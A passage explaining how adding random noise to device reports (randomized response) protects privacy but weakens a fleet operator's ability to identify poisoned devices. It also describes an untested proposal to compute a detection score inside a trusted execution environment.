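Adding random noise protects users better but makes the detector less useful. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes describe a method in which a device sometimes replaces its true answer with a random one. Suppose each device reports only whether the detector has flagged it, and half the time reports the result of a coin toss instead. In the earlier example with 1,000 devices, ten of them poisoned, about 348 devices would report a flag. The server could still estimate from these reports that the detector had flagged about 196 devices, but it would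 not know which ones. The share of reported flags that came from poisoned devices would fall from 4 to 2 percent. The operator could therefore track the number of flagged devices across the fleet but would find it even harder to identify which devices to exclude.

Keeping the readings on the device and sending only the score protects privacy without adding noise, but then the operator has to trust the device's calculation. Kuchida suggests using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor like the one SLAPP uses, but did not build or test this. The protected area could calculate the DCPI, sign it and send nothing else. The operator could then rely on the calculation without seeing the readings, provided the readings reached the protected area unaltered.
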